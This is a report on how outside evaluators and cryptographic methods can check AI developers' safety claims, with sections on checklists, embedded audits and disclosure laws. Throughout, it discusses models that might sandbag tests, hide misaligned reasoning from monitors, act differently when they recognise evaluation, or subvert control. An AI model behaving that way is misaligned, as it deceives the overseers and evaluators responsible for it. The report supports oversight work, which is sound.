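When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. But if OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, METR might have seen the same result. METR hadn't watched the training, so it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading.

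METR later put a similar list to Anthropic and printed the questions in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The list has ten assumptions, and the developer says whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. The main ones are:

| What the developer confirms | What could go wrong if it isn't true |
|---|---|
| It did no training that would quietly lower the model's abilities in autonomy or AI research | The model could regain abilities that the tests missed |
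| METR's access was good enough to get about the best performance seen inside the company | METR's scores would be too low |
| The model has no surprising features, such as a new way of learning during use, that METR doesn't know about | METR would have tested a weaker system than the one the company uses |
| It did not punish the model for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour | The model could have learned to hide such reasoning |
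| It monitored the model for "playing dumb" during training and never saw it | Low scores could be an act |

METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, but it revealed that one of them changed. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. The new answer supported one of METR's main objections, that Claude Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad goals without writing about them.

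The first answer could have been an honest mistake, since a company can be wrong about its own training. A checklist is therefore much more useful when someone follows up on the answers. METR asked for more detail on five topics, and one answer changed. It chose those topics because they mattered to its conclusions, so the error rate may be different for the other answers, but some of those could also be wrong.

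### What METR took on trust

Anthropic argued in its pilot report that Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review of it and samples of test data. It also got permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR agreed that the risk was low.

To check the answers on the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies. If one of the answers was false and 30% of the relevant employees knew it, a single interview with a randomly chosen, candid employee would miss the problem 70% of the time, and ten such interviews would miss it about 3%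 of the time (0.7^10).

METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", a measure of training effort that adjusts for better methods. These estimates were part of Anthropic's case that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had only Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well. METR found that they were fairly small, that the public version marked each one where it occurred, and that Anthropic's reasons for them were sound. It also named the only redactions that mattered to its assessment, which concerned effective compute and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. This helps readers, who can't tell whether a blacked-out line matters. But METR could compare only the two versions of the report, so it couldn't vouch for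 anything Anthropic had left out of both.

Because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR's criticism had already become milder by then because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six and 17, which readers know only because METR gave both sets of counts in a footnote.

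### The promise of employee-like access

METR had unusually good access for 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. Many test only the final version, shortly before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

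In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised outside evaluators more access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their access and terms.

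OpenAI's first agreements, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, gave evaluators less than this. One of them, the non-profit lab Transluce, says plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but was still glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. (OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord.)

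### Testing a claim that could fail

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the obvious objection in its title. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a company login and still learn little about whether a claim is true.

Apollo's answer is to start from the claim. In the design that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes, the developer states a safety claim, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it, and the public gets a report of the result. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this approach to "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it. Apollo wants developers to be able to make four claims:

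1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

Each claim needs different evidence. An evaluator can look for counterexamples to the first claim in training data and reward records, and can try to disprove the second with new tests.

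The third claim is easy to falsify, since one attempt is enough, but very hard to verify. Suppose a company's staff ran a million sessions with a model, and evaluators with access to all of them read 3,000 at random and found no attempts. They could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of attempts is below about one in 1,000, but that would still allow up to about 1,000 attempts across all the sessions. If the evaluators would recognise only half of the attempts they read, there could be about 2,000. An automated monitor could check all million sessions, but then the third claim would depend on the fourth.

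OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, also start from claims. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles as defining a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, which should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "Performance on our internal evaluation improved" would fail this definition because it names no risk or conditions. OpenAI wants assessors to examine whole safety cases, including whether staff followed the conditions in them and whether training rewarded deception. It also wants assessors to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means with partial knowledge of how the system works.

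An evaluation built on the developer's claims can miss the claim that most needs testing, because the developer may never make it. Apollo reduces this problem by naming the claims itself. The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of only validating the methods a company has chosen.

### Who controls the report

Two of OpenAI's pilots show how it applied its principles. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company examining the four areas above. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks, starting in early December, in which its staff will review some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic:

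| Arrangement | Who picks the claims | Who controls publication | Who pays | What readers learn about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic, in its risk report; METR added the checklist | METR, after Anthropic had reviewed the text | The review doesn't say | Where the redactions are and which ones matter |
| METR's work at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic, in its risk report; METR also estimated the pace of progress | METR, but Anthropic could remove non-public information | No fee; METR had free use of the models | What kinds of evidence Anthropic removed and whether the findings depended on them |
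| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo proposed all four; OpenAI selects the models and data | Apollo, but OpenAI may request redactions | Any fee is unclear; OpenAI provides tools and computing, and Apollo Research excludes staff who have a financial interest in the company | Effects of redactions, and questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI selects the tests; Transluce can ask for more | Transluce, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | What Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions |

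OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so, which at least tells readers that something is missing.

The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. A company may use its most capable model internally for months, and during that time readers will learn nothing from Transluce about how well OpenAI's tests work on it. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, so someone with authority will see them.

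Some developers have also kept the right to block a report. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about misaligned models, although it removed nothing from the review. A favourable report can still be useful evidence when the developer had a veto. Suppose an evaluator always endorses a true claim and catches a false one 80% of the time. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 5, whether or not the developer could have blocked a bad report.

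An endorsement is weaker evidence when the developer can commission several reviews and block the unfavorable ones. If each of four independent reviews has a 20% chance of endorsing a false claim, the chance of at least one endorsement is 59% (1 − 0.8^4), and a true claim is only about 1.7 times as likely to get one. Readers can guard against this if they know how many reviews began. OpenAI named its assessors at the start, so readers can notice if one of them never reports.

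An assessor's role also affects whether its work can verify a public claim. Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's programme, studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for this work, and the arrangement looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an independent check on what OpenAI tells the public.

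All of these arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill. Torchbearer Community objects that evaluators rely on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of nondisclosure agreements. Refusing payment doesn't remove that dependence, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to invite it back. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can be frank, but readers can't see any criticism that evaluators withheld.

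### How sure an audit can make a reader

An endorsement from an outsider can mean anything from "the company's account seems plausible" to "we checked everything ourselves". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to separate these. For a reader, they amount to roughly this:

| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines one system | The claim about this system holds if the company's information was accurate |
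| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The claim holds unless the company was wrong or misleading about something the auditor couldn't check |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | The claim is unlikely to rest on an unchecked statement, but serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The claim holds even if the reader doesn't trust the company |

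The proposal describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, so METR's 2025 reviews were at that level at best. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic this autumn probably came closer to AAL-2 on the narrow question of research speed. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so even a good outside review still leaves readers partly dependent on the developer's honesty.

Audit conclusions also go out of date. Under the proposal, each conclusion would include the conditions under which it is valid and would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

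There may not be enough qualified people to do all this. GovAI wants embedded assessments to cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. With teams the size of Apollo's, covering these three areas at five companies would take 90 people working all year. METR is already part of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements. If the same few organisations review everyone, they are likely to share blind spots, and losing access to one company would hurt them badly.

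Readers who rely on outside evaluators still have to trust a private body, but METR and Transluce have the advantage of not selling the models they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This overseer could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Several of its contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they are proposing rules for their own field, some of which would constrain their employers.

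### Whether companies act on the findings

A problem may go unfixed even after it is published. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 1,120 findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies. The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

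A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The 86% may therefore include findings that companies addressed without saying so. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Governments did little to fill the gap. The Belfer Center researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those for food, drugs and transport. Until such procedures exist, readers can check whether a developer's next system card covers the problems outsiders found in the last model and reports a result on the same test after the fix.

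## Proving facts about a secret test without publishing it

Anyone who relies on METR or Apollo has to trust the evaluator's account of what it saw. Developers can reduce this dependence by proving some facts about a secret test to everyone. The methods range in effort from adding one line of text to a system card to using many times as much computing power as the test itself.

Suppose a developer writes that "violations fell from 6% to 4% on our internal test", meaning that the old model broke the rules on 12 of 200 prompts and the new one on 8. A gap this small is weak evidence of improvement even if the figures are accurate. Readers also can't tell whether the figures are accurate, or whether the developer chose this test only after seeing the results.

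### Fixing the test in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a test's hash before running the test, while keeping the test itself secret. If the developer later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the published hash to see whether the file has changed. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment.

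The file should contain everything the developer might want to change after seeing the results: the questions, the scoring rule, the exact versions of both models, the number of runs, and the pass mark, here the smallest drop the developer will call an improvement. Each part needs its own hash so the developer can reveal the pass mark without revealing the questions. Each part also needs a long random string added before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise hash every plausible pass mark until one matched.

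A published hash shows that the test file existed by the publication date, but not that the developer hadn't already run the test. The developer could try ten tests in private and publish the hash of the one its model did best on. Readers can rule this out only if the hash is older than the model, so a developer might print the hashes of its next model's tests in the current model's card. Even then, its staff could tune the next model until it passed.

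A developer could also exploit the scheme by publishing the hashes of 20 tests and later revealing only the one that showed a gain. The revealed file would match its hash, but the result would be no stronger evidence than any other best result out of 20.

A public register of all planned tests closes this loophole. For each test, the developer would enter the hash, the general subject, the model to be tested and the date the result is due. An outside body would keep the register so the developer couldn't quietly delete an entry. Readers would know that there were 20 tests, and would either find the other 19 results or notice that they were missing. They could also apply a stricter threshold to a single success, such as a gain that chance would produce once in 400 tests (5% ÷ 20) instead of once in 20.

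Developers could still run unregistered tests, as long as they didn't use them to support a claim. This matters because a rule that forces companies to reveal every result can lead them to test less.

### Letting chance pick the questions

Outsiders can't tell whether the developer scored a secret test correctly, but the developer can let them check a random sample. It first commits to the full list of questions, replies and scores by publishing a separate hash for each item. It also names a public source of random numbers and a future time. The number that appears at that time determines which items the developer must reveal, so neither side can choose them. Outsiders then check each revealed item against its hash and score it again.

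If the developer has mis-scored 10% of the items, the chance that a sample of 30 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

Outsiders would therefore very probably notice a grader that was wrong this often. But a much lower error rate could produce the whole improvement from 6% to 4%, which is a difference of only four prompts. The grader would only have to miss four of the new model's violations, or 2% of its replies. A sample of 30 items would include at least one of those four less than half the time. If outsiders found no mistakes in the sample, they could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 10%, which is five times the 2-point improvement. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, they would need to see about 105 of the 200 items.

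The sample also lets outsiders read some of the questions. Reading thirty is enough to notice if, for example, a test of "harmful requests" consists mostly of requests for rude jokes.

Those questions are then no longer secret, and releasing 30 with every card would use up a 200-question test in seven cards. A test with several thousand questions would last much longer. If the questions are about weapons, the developer could show the sample to vetted specialists instead, but the public would have to trust the specialists.

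### Retired tests and public twins

When a developer replaces a test, it can publish the old one in full. If the old test's hash matches the one in earlier cards, outsiders know exactly which test those cards reported, and can repeat it on any old model that is still available. If they get the same scores, they have some reason to trust the developer's current ones. But this evidence comes late, and developers often retire a test because it has become too easy, so its replacement may differ in ways that matter.

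Outsiders can learn more about the current test from a public twin, a published set of prompts made the same way as the secret ones. The developer writes, say, 2,000 prompts by a single method, splits them in half at random, publishes one half with the new model's card and keeps the other secret. Because the split is random, a model that has trained on neither half should do about equally well on both. Outsiders can run the public half themselves.

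To compare the halves, readers need the number of prompts in each and every model's score on each. Suppose the developer reports that the new model broke the rules on 4% of the secret half. With 1,000 prompts in each half, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percentage points. Outsiders who measured 7% on the public half would have good reason to question the secret score. With only 200 prompts in each half, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the same gap could well be chance.

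The public twin of a secret test works best for the model released with it. Later models may have trained on the public prompts, which would make them look safer than they are. If a later model breaks the rules on 1% of the public prompts but 4% of the secret ones, it has probably learned the public prompts rather than the general rule.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

So far, the developer could still have produced the replies with a different model from the one named in the card. Attested execution addresses this with a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. It works like this:

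1. The sealed area starts up from published software, and the chip signs a record of what it has loaded.
2. The developer and the auditor check that record. The developer then sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
3. The test runs and outputs a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

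Users can later talk to the model in another sealed area, where each reply comes with a signed statement that the model with that result produced it.

The arrangement is especially useful when an outside body writes the test. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't tune the model against them, and the outside body never gets the model. When the developer writes its own test, the signed statement proves only that the developer didn't make up the score or swap the model.

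The prototype was slow because Amazon's sealed areas had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but they list prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, which differ by a factor of about 48. They expect GPUs with sealed areas to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times. But in 2025 such GPUs couldn't yet work together on one model, which ruled out the largest models.

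Compression also changes the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full version 58.9%, so an attested score for the compressed version doesn't verify the full version's score.

An attested score can also be good by chance. Schnabl and colleagues tested the compressed model for toxic replies in three set-ups, using 500 prompts in each. Its replies were toxic in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases, and they attribute such differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. A developer with signed statements for the highest and lowest figures could publish only the lowest, and so report nearly a third fewer toxic replies from the same model.

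Readers also have to trust the maker of the hardware. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia does not include "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats its H100 chip protects against. This exception is significant if the developer keeps the machine in its own building. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

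### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, readers don't have to trust a chip maker. The proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is roughly "I have a model with this fingerprint, and it turns this prompt into this reply". The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay secret.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations, using a kind that is short and quick to check. Their software rewrites a model's calculations as a list of equations that all hold only if the model carried out every step correctly. The developer proves that it knows weights that satisfy these equations. It makes one proof for each answer and bundles the proofs with the model's fingerprint, so that anyone can add up the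 score. The developer can also use a further proof to hide the answers and reveal only the total.

South and colleagues also discuss how a developer could publish the hash of a secret test and prove the scores of successive models on it. This would show improvement over time without revealing any questions. Proving that violations fell from 6% to 4% is a very similar task.

In 2024 the method was far too slow for that. The largest language model South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters, and each proof took about 46 minutes. Because each token needs its own proof, proving a 1,000-token reply would have taken about 32 days unless the developer ran many proofs in parallel.

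On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model the provider names, not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that one earlier system had managed this but needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 GPU.

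*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes how FlashProve works. The provider first spends about 39 minutes computing a fingerprint of the weights, which it publishes and can use for about 16 million requests. It then makes a proof for each request. FlashProve's workload depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters Maverick uses for each token, rather than on its total parameter count. FlashProve proves finished replies in batches, and is more than six times as fast with 24 requests in a batch as with one.

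| | South and colleagues (2024) | Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Largest language model | 250,000 parameters | 8 billion, compressed | 400 billion, compressed |
| Speed | 46 minutes per token | 1.84 tokens per second | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model on GPUs | Not given | About 48 times the price | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
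| What readers must trust | The proof system and its software | The hardware maker | The proof system and its software |

Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound. But the protocol exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean text and the code that runs), and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match, so someone has to compare them by hand before trusting the software.

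FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for many single questions, but not for the long conversations and agent tasks in which recent Claude models did worse than their predecessors. It also hides only the weights from the verifier, who sees the prompt and the reply, and a developer with a secret test wants to hide those too. South and colleagues consider long replies much harder to prove than multiple-choice answers, because the developer would have to prove every token in the right order and then prove the scoring. If the grader is another AI model, its verdicts need proofs as well, and no such proof is possible for verdicts from human graders.

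A developer could also run a prompt several times and prove only the best reply. Suppose a model picks its words partly at random and breaks the rules 6% of the time on every prompt. A developer that ran each prompt twice and proved only the better reply could report a violation rate of 0.36% (0.06²), and every proof would be valid. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit in advance to the number of runs and to the random numbers the model uses.

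Such proofs may be more useful after the test, for showing that the public is getting the model that the evaluators examined. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes this as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. South and colleagues suggest that users could challenge the provider to prove randomly chosen replies, so it wouldn't have to prove every one. If a provider used a different model for 1% of requests, 300 random challenges would expose it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

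### Records that others can rerun

Most developers publish far less than any of these methods would require. *Evaluation Cards* collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum reply length. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties disclosed 16.6% of these settings and the developers disclosed none.

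In addition, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. When several organisations did report the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. The cards put settings, sources and disagreements in one place, but leave the record of what a developer committed to before a test to separate registers.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want a leading machine-learning conference to enforce disclosure. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the material needed to check it. How strong a claim they could make would depend on who can see that material:

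| Who can see the material | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Everyone; a substitute dataset, such as a public twin, may replace the real one | Anything the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside | Background only, and never that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

The statement "violations fell from 6% to 4%" would be exempt from the rules as a plain description, but the rules would apply if the authors used it to argue that the model was safe enough to release. This distinction is sensible, but the proposal covers only papers submitted to the conference, and developers don't submit their system cards for peer review.

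In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed that safety cases, which are structured arguments for safety, be replayable. Buhl, Sett and colleagues note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that aviation and nuclear power already use them. To replay the evidence behind a safety case, an outsider would need the same model, settings and questions, or a way to have someone else rerun the test and prove the result.

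An exact replay is rarely possible, even with all of these. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave the model Qwen-3-235B the same input 1,000 times, at a setting meant to remove randomness, and got 80 different outputs. Small differences in the order of the calculations were enough to change the text. A developer should therefore say in advance how far a replayed score may differ from the original before the safety case fails. If a replay of the 200 prompts found 9 violations instead of 8, that would be very little reason to doubt the original score.

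### One claim through every step

The invented results below show what could happen to the claim that violations fell from 6% to 4%.

| Step | What happens | What is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and register | The developer had registered four tests of 200 prompts before training the new model. On the other three, violations went from 9 to 10, from 15 to 14, and from 7 to 7 | The drop from 12 to 8 was the best of four results. In total, violations went from 43 to 39 in 800 |
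| Random sample | Outsiders re-score 30 prompts and find a violation by the new model that the grader missed. The developer then re-scores the whole test | 13 violations by the old model and 11 by the new one, or 6.5% and 5.5% |
| Retired test | Outsiders rerun an earlier test on an old model and get close to the published score | The same figures, but less reason to suspect that the developer cheats |
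| Public twin | Outsiders run 2,000 public prompts and get 6.2% for the old model and 5.6% for the new one | A drop of 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 |
| Sealed hardware or zero-knowledge proof | The developer shows that the two models named in the card gave all 400 replies | The same figures, now tied to the right models |

The developer should now write that it found no clear change in violations.

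For a model like Maverick, proving the 400 replies at FlashProve's speed would take about an hour on one H100, after 39 minutes of preparation for each of the two models. The proofs would take up about 7.5 gigabytes, and checking them would take nearly two hours. In this example, the register and the twin changed the conclusion, but the proof, the most advanced step, did not. It would have mattered more if the developer had tested one snapshot and released another.

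### Whether the test measures safety

A developer could complete every step with a test that has little to do with safety. The 200 prompts might all be blunt requests that both models easily recognise, while people who want to do harm ask indirectly. The violation rate on indirect requests could have doubled without affecting the score. South and colleagues write that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and that a proven score on a hidden test carries no information without some knowledge of the test.

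A proof also cannot show why a model behaved well. The proofs would still be valid if the new model refused only because it recognised a test.

Random samples, retired tests and public twins let specialists read some of the questions and judge whether they resemble real attempts to cause harm. Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs keep the questions hidden. To find out whether a lower score means less harm, someone also has to compare the test results with what the model does in ordinary use.

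## What the law makes developers disclose, and to whom

California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish some documents and give others to an authority. The authority's version can contain far more than the public one. None of the three requires developers to prove their scores with hashes or sealed hardware.

### California's transparency report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties fall on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises:

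- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its own published safety framework

A developer can put all this in its system card. SB 53 requires only summaries, so the developer doesn't have to disclose the questions, scoring rule, baseline, sample size or number of tests it ran. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested the model for biological risks, found it below the threshold and used no outside evaluators. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to follow industry best practice, which could include a voluntary reporting standard such as STREAM.

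According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had outside auditors check every year, starting in 2030, whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final text doesn't include these audits.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Most tests of hateful content or conversations about self-harm fall outside this definition. For example, Google's results from testing Gemini 2.5 Flash against its content rules wouldn't have belonged in the required summaries.

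A developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements apply only to material removed from a document, so they do not require a developer to explain why it never mentioned a test.

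### When a claim about a hidden test breaks the law

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it is following its safety framework. Neither rule applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Sincerely believing a claim isn't enough if the developer had no reasonable grounds for it.

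There is no exception for claims based on confidential tests. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. To show that such a claim was misleading, the attorney general would need the confidential results, which developers don't have to submit. The attorney general might learn of them from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation. These staff would often know what a card had left out.

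Some cases would be hard to decide, such as Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The statement was consistent with the company's private estimate of just under 2, and faster research isn't in itself one of the three kinds of catastrophe. A court would have to decide whether the wording misled readers about one of those catastrophes or, if the factor of 2 is part of the framework Anthropic published under SB 53, about the company's compliance with that framework.

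The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large developers are liable for it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't get these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

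### New York's law takes effect in January

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet.

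In the amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the rules on transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements are nearly identical to California's. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it or having good reason to believe it happened |
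| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | No general power | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for employees who report violations | Yes | None in this Act |

The new office's power to add reporting duties could matter most for unpublished tests. The office may consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could try to make developers publish sample sizes or list every test they ran, which neither state requires now.

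### The European report that the public doesn't see

In the EU, the fullest account of a model's tests goes to a regulator, while developers in California publish their reports online (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety chapter of a code of practice describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is optional, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

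The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company that signs it to give the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time the company puts the model on the market. The report can't have redactions unless national security law requires them. The company may send the report up to 15 business days late if it immediately supplies an interim version and the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith.

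The code covers "systemic risks", which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For the evaluations relevant to these risks, the company must report:

- all results
- what tasks the tests contained, and how the company ran and scored them
- how it got the best performance out of the model
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where there are any, and across model versions and test settings
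- "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation"

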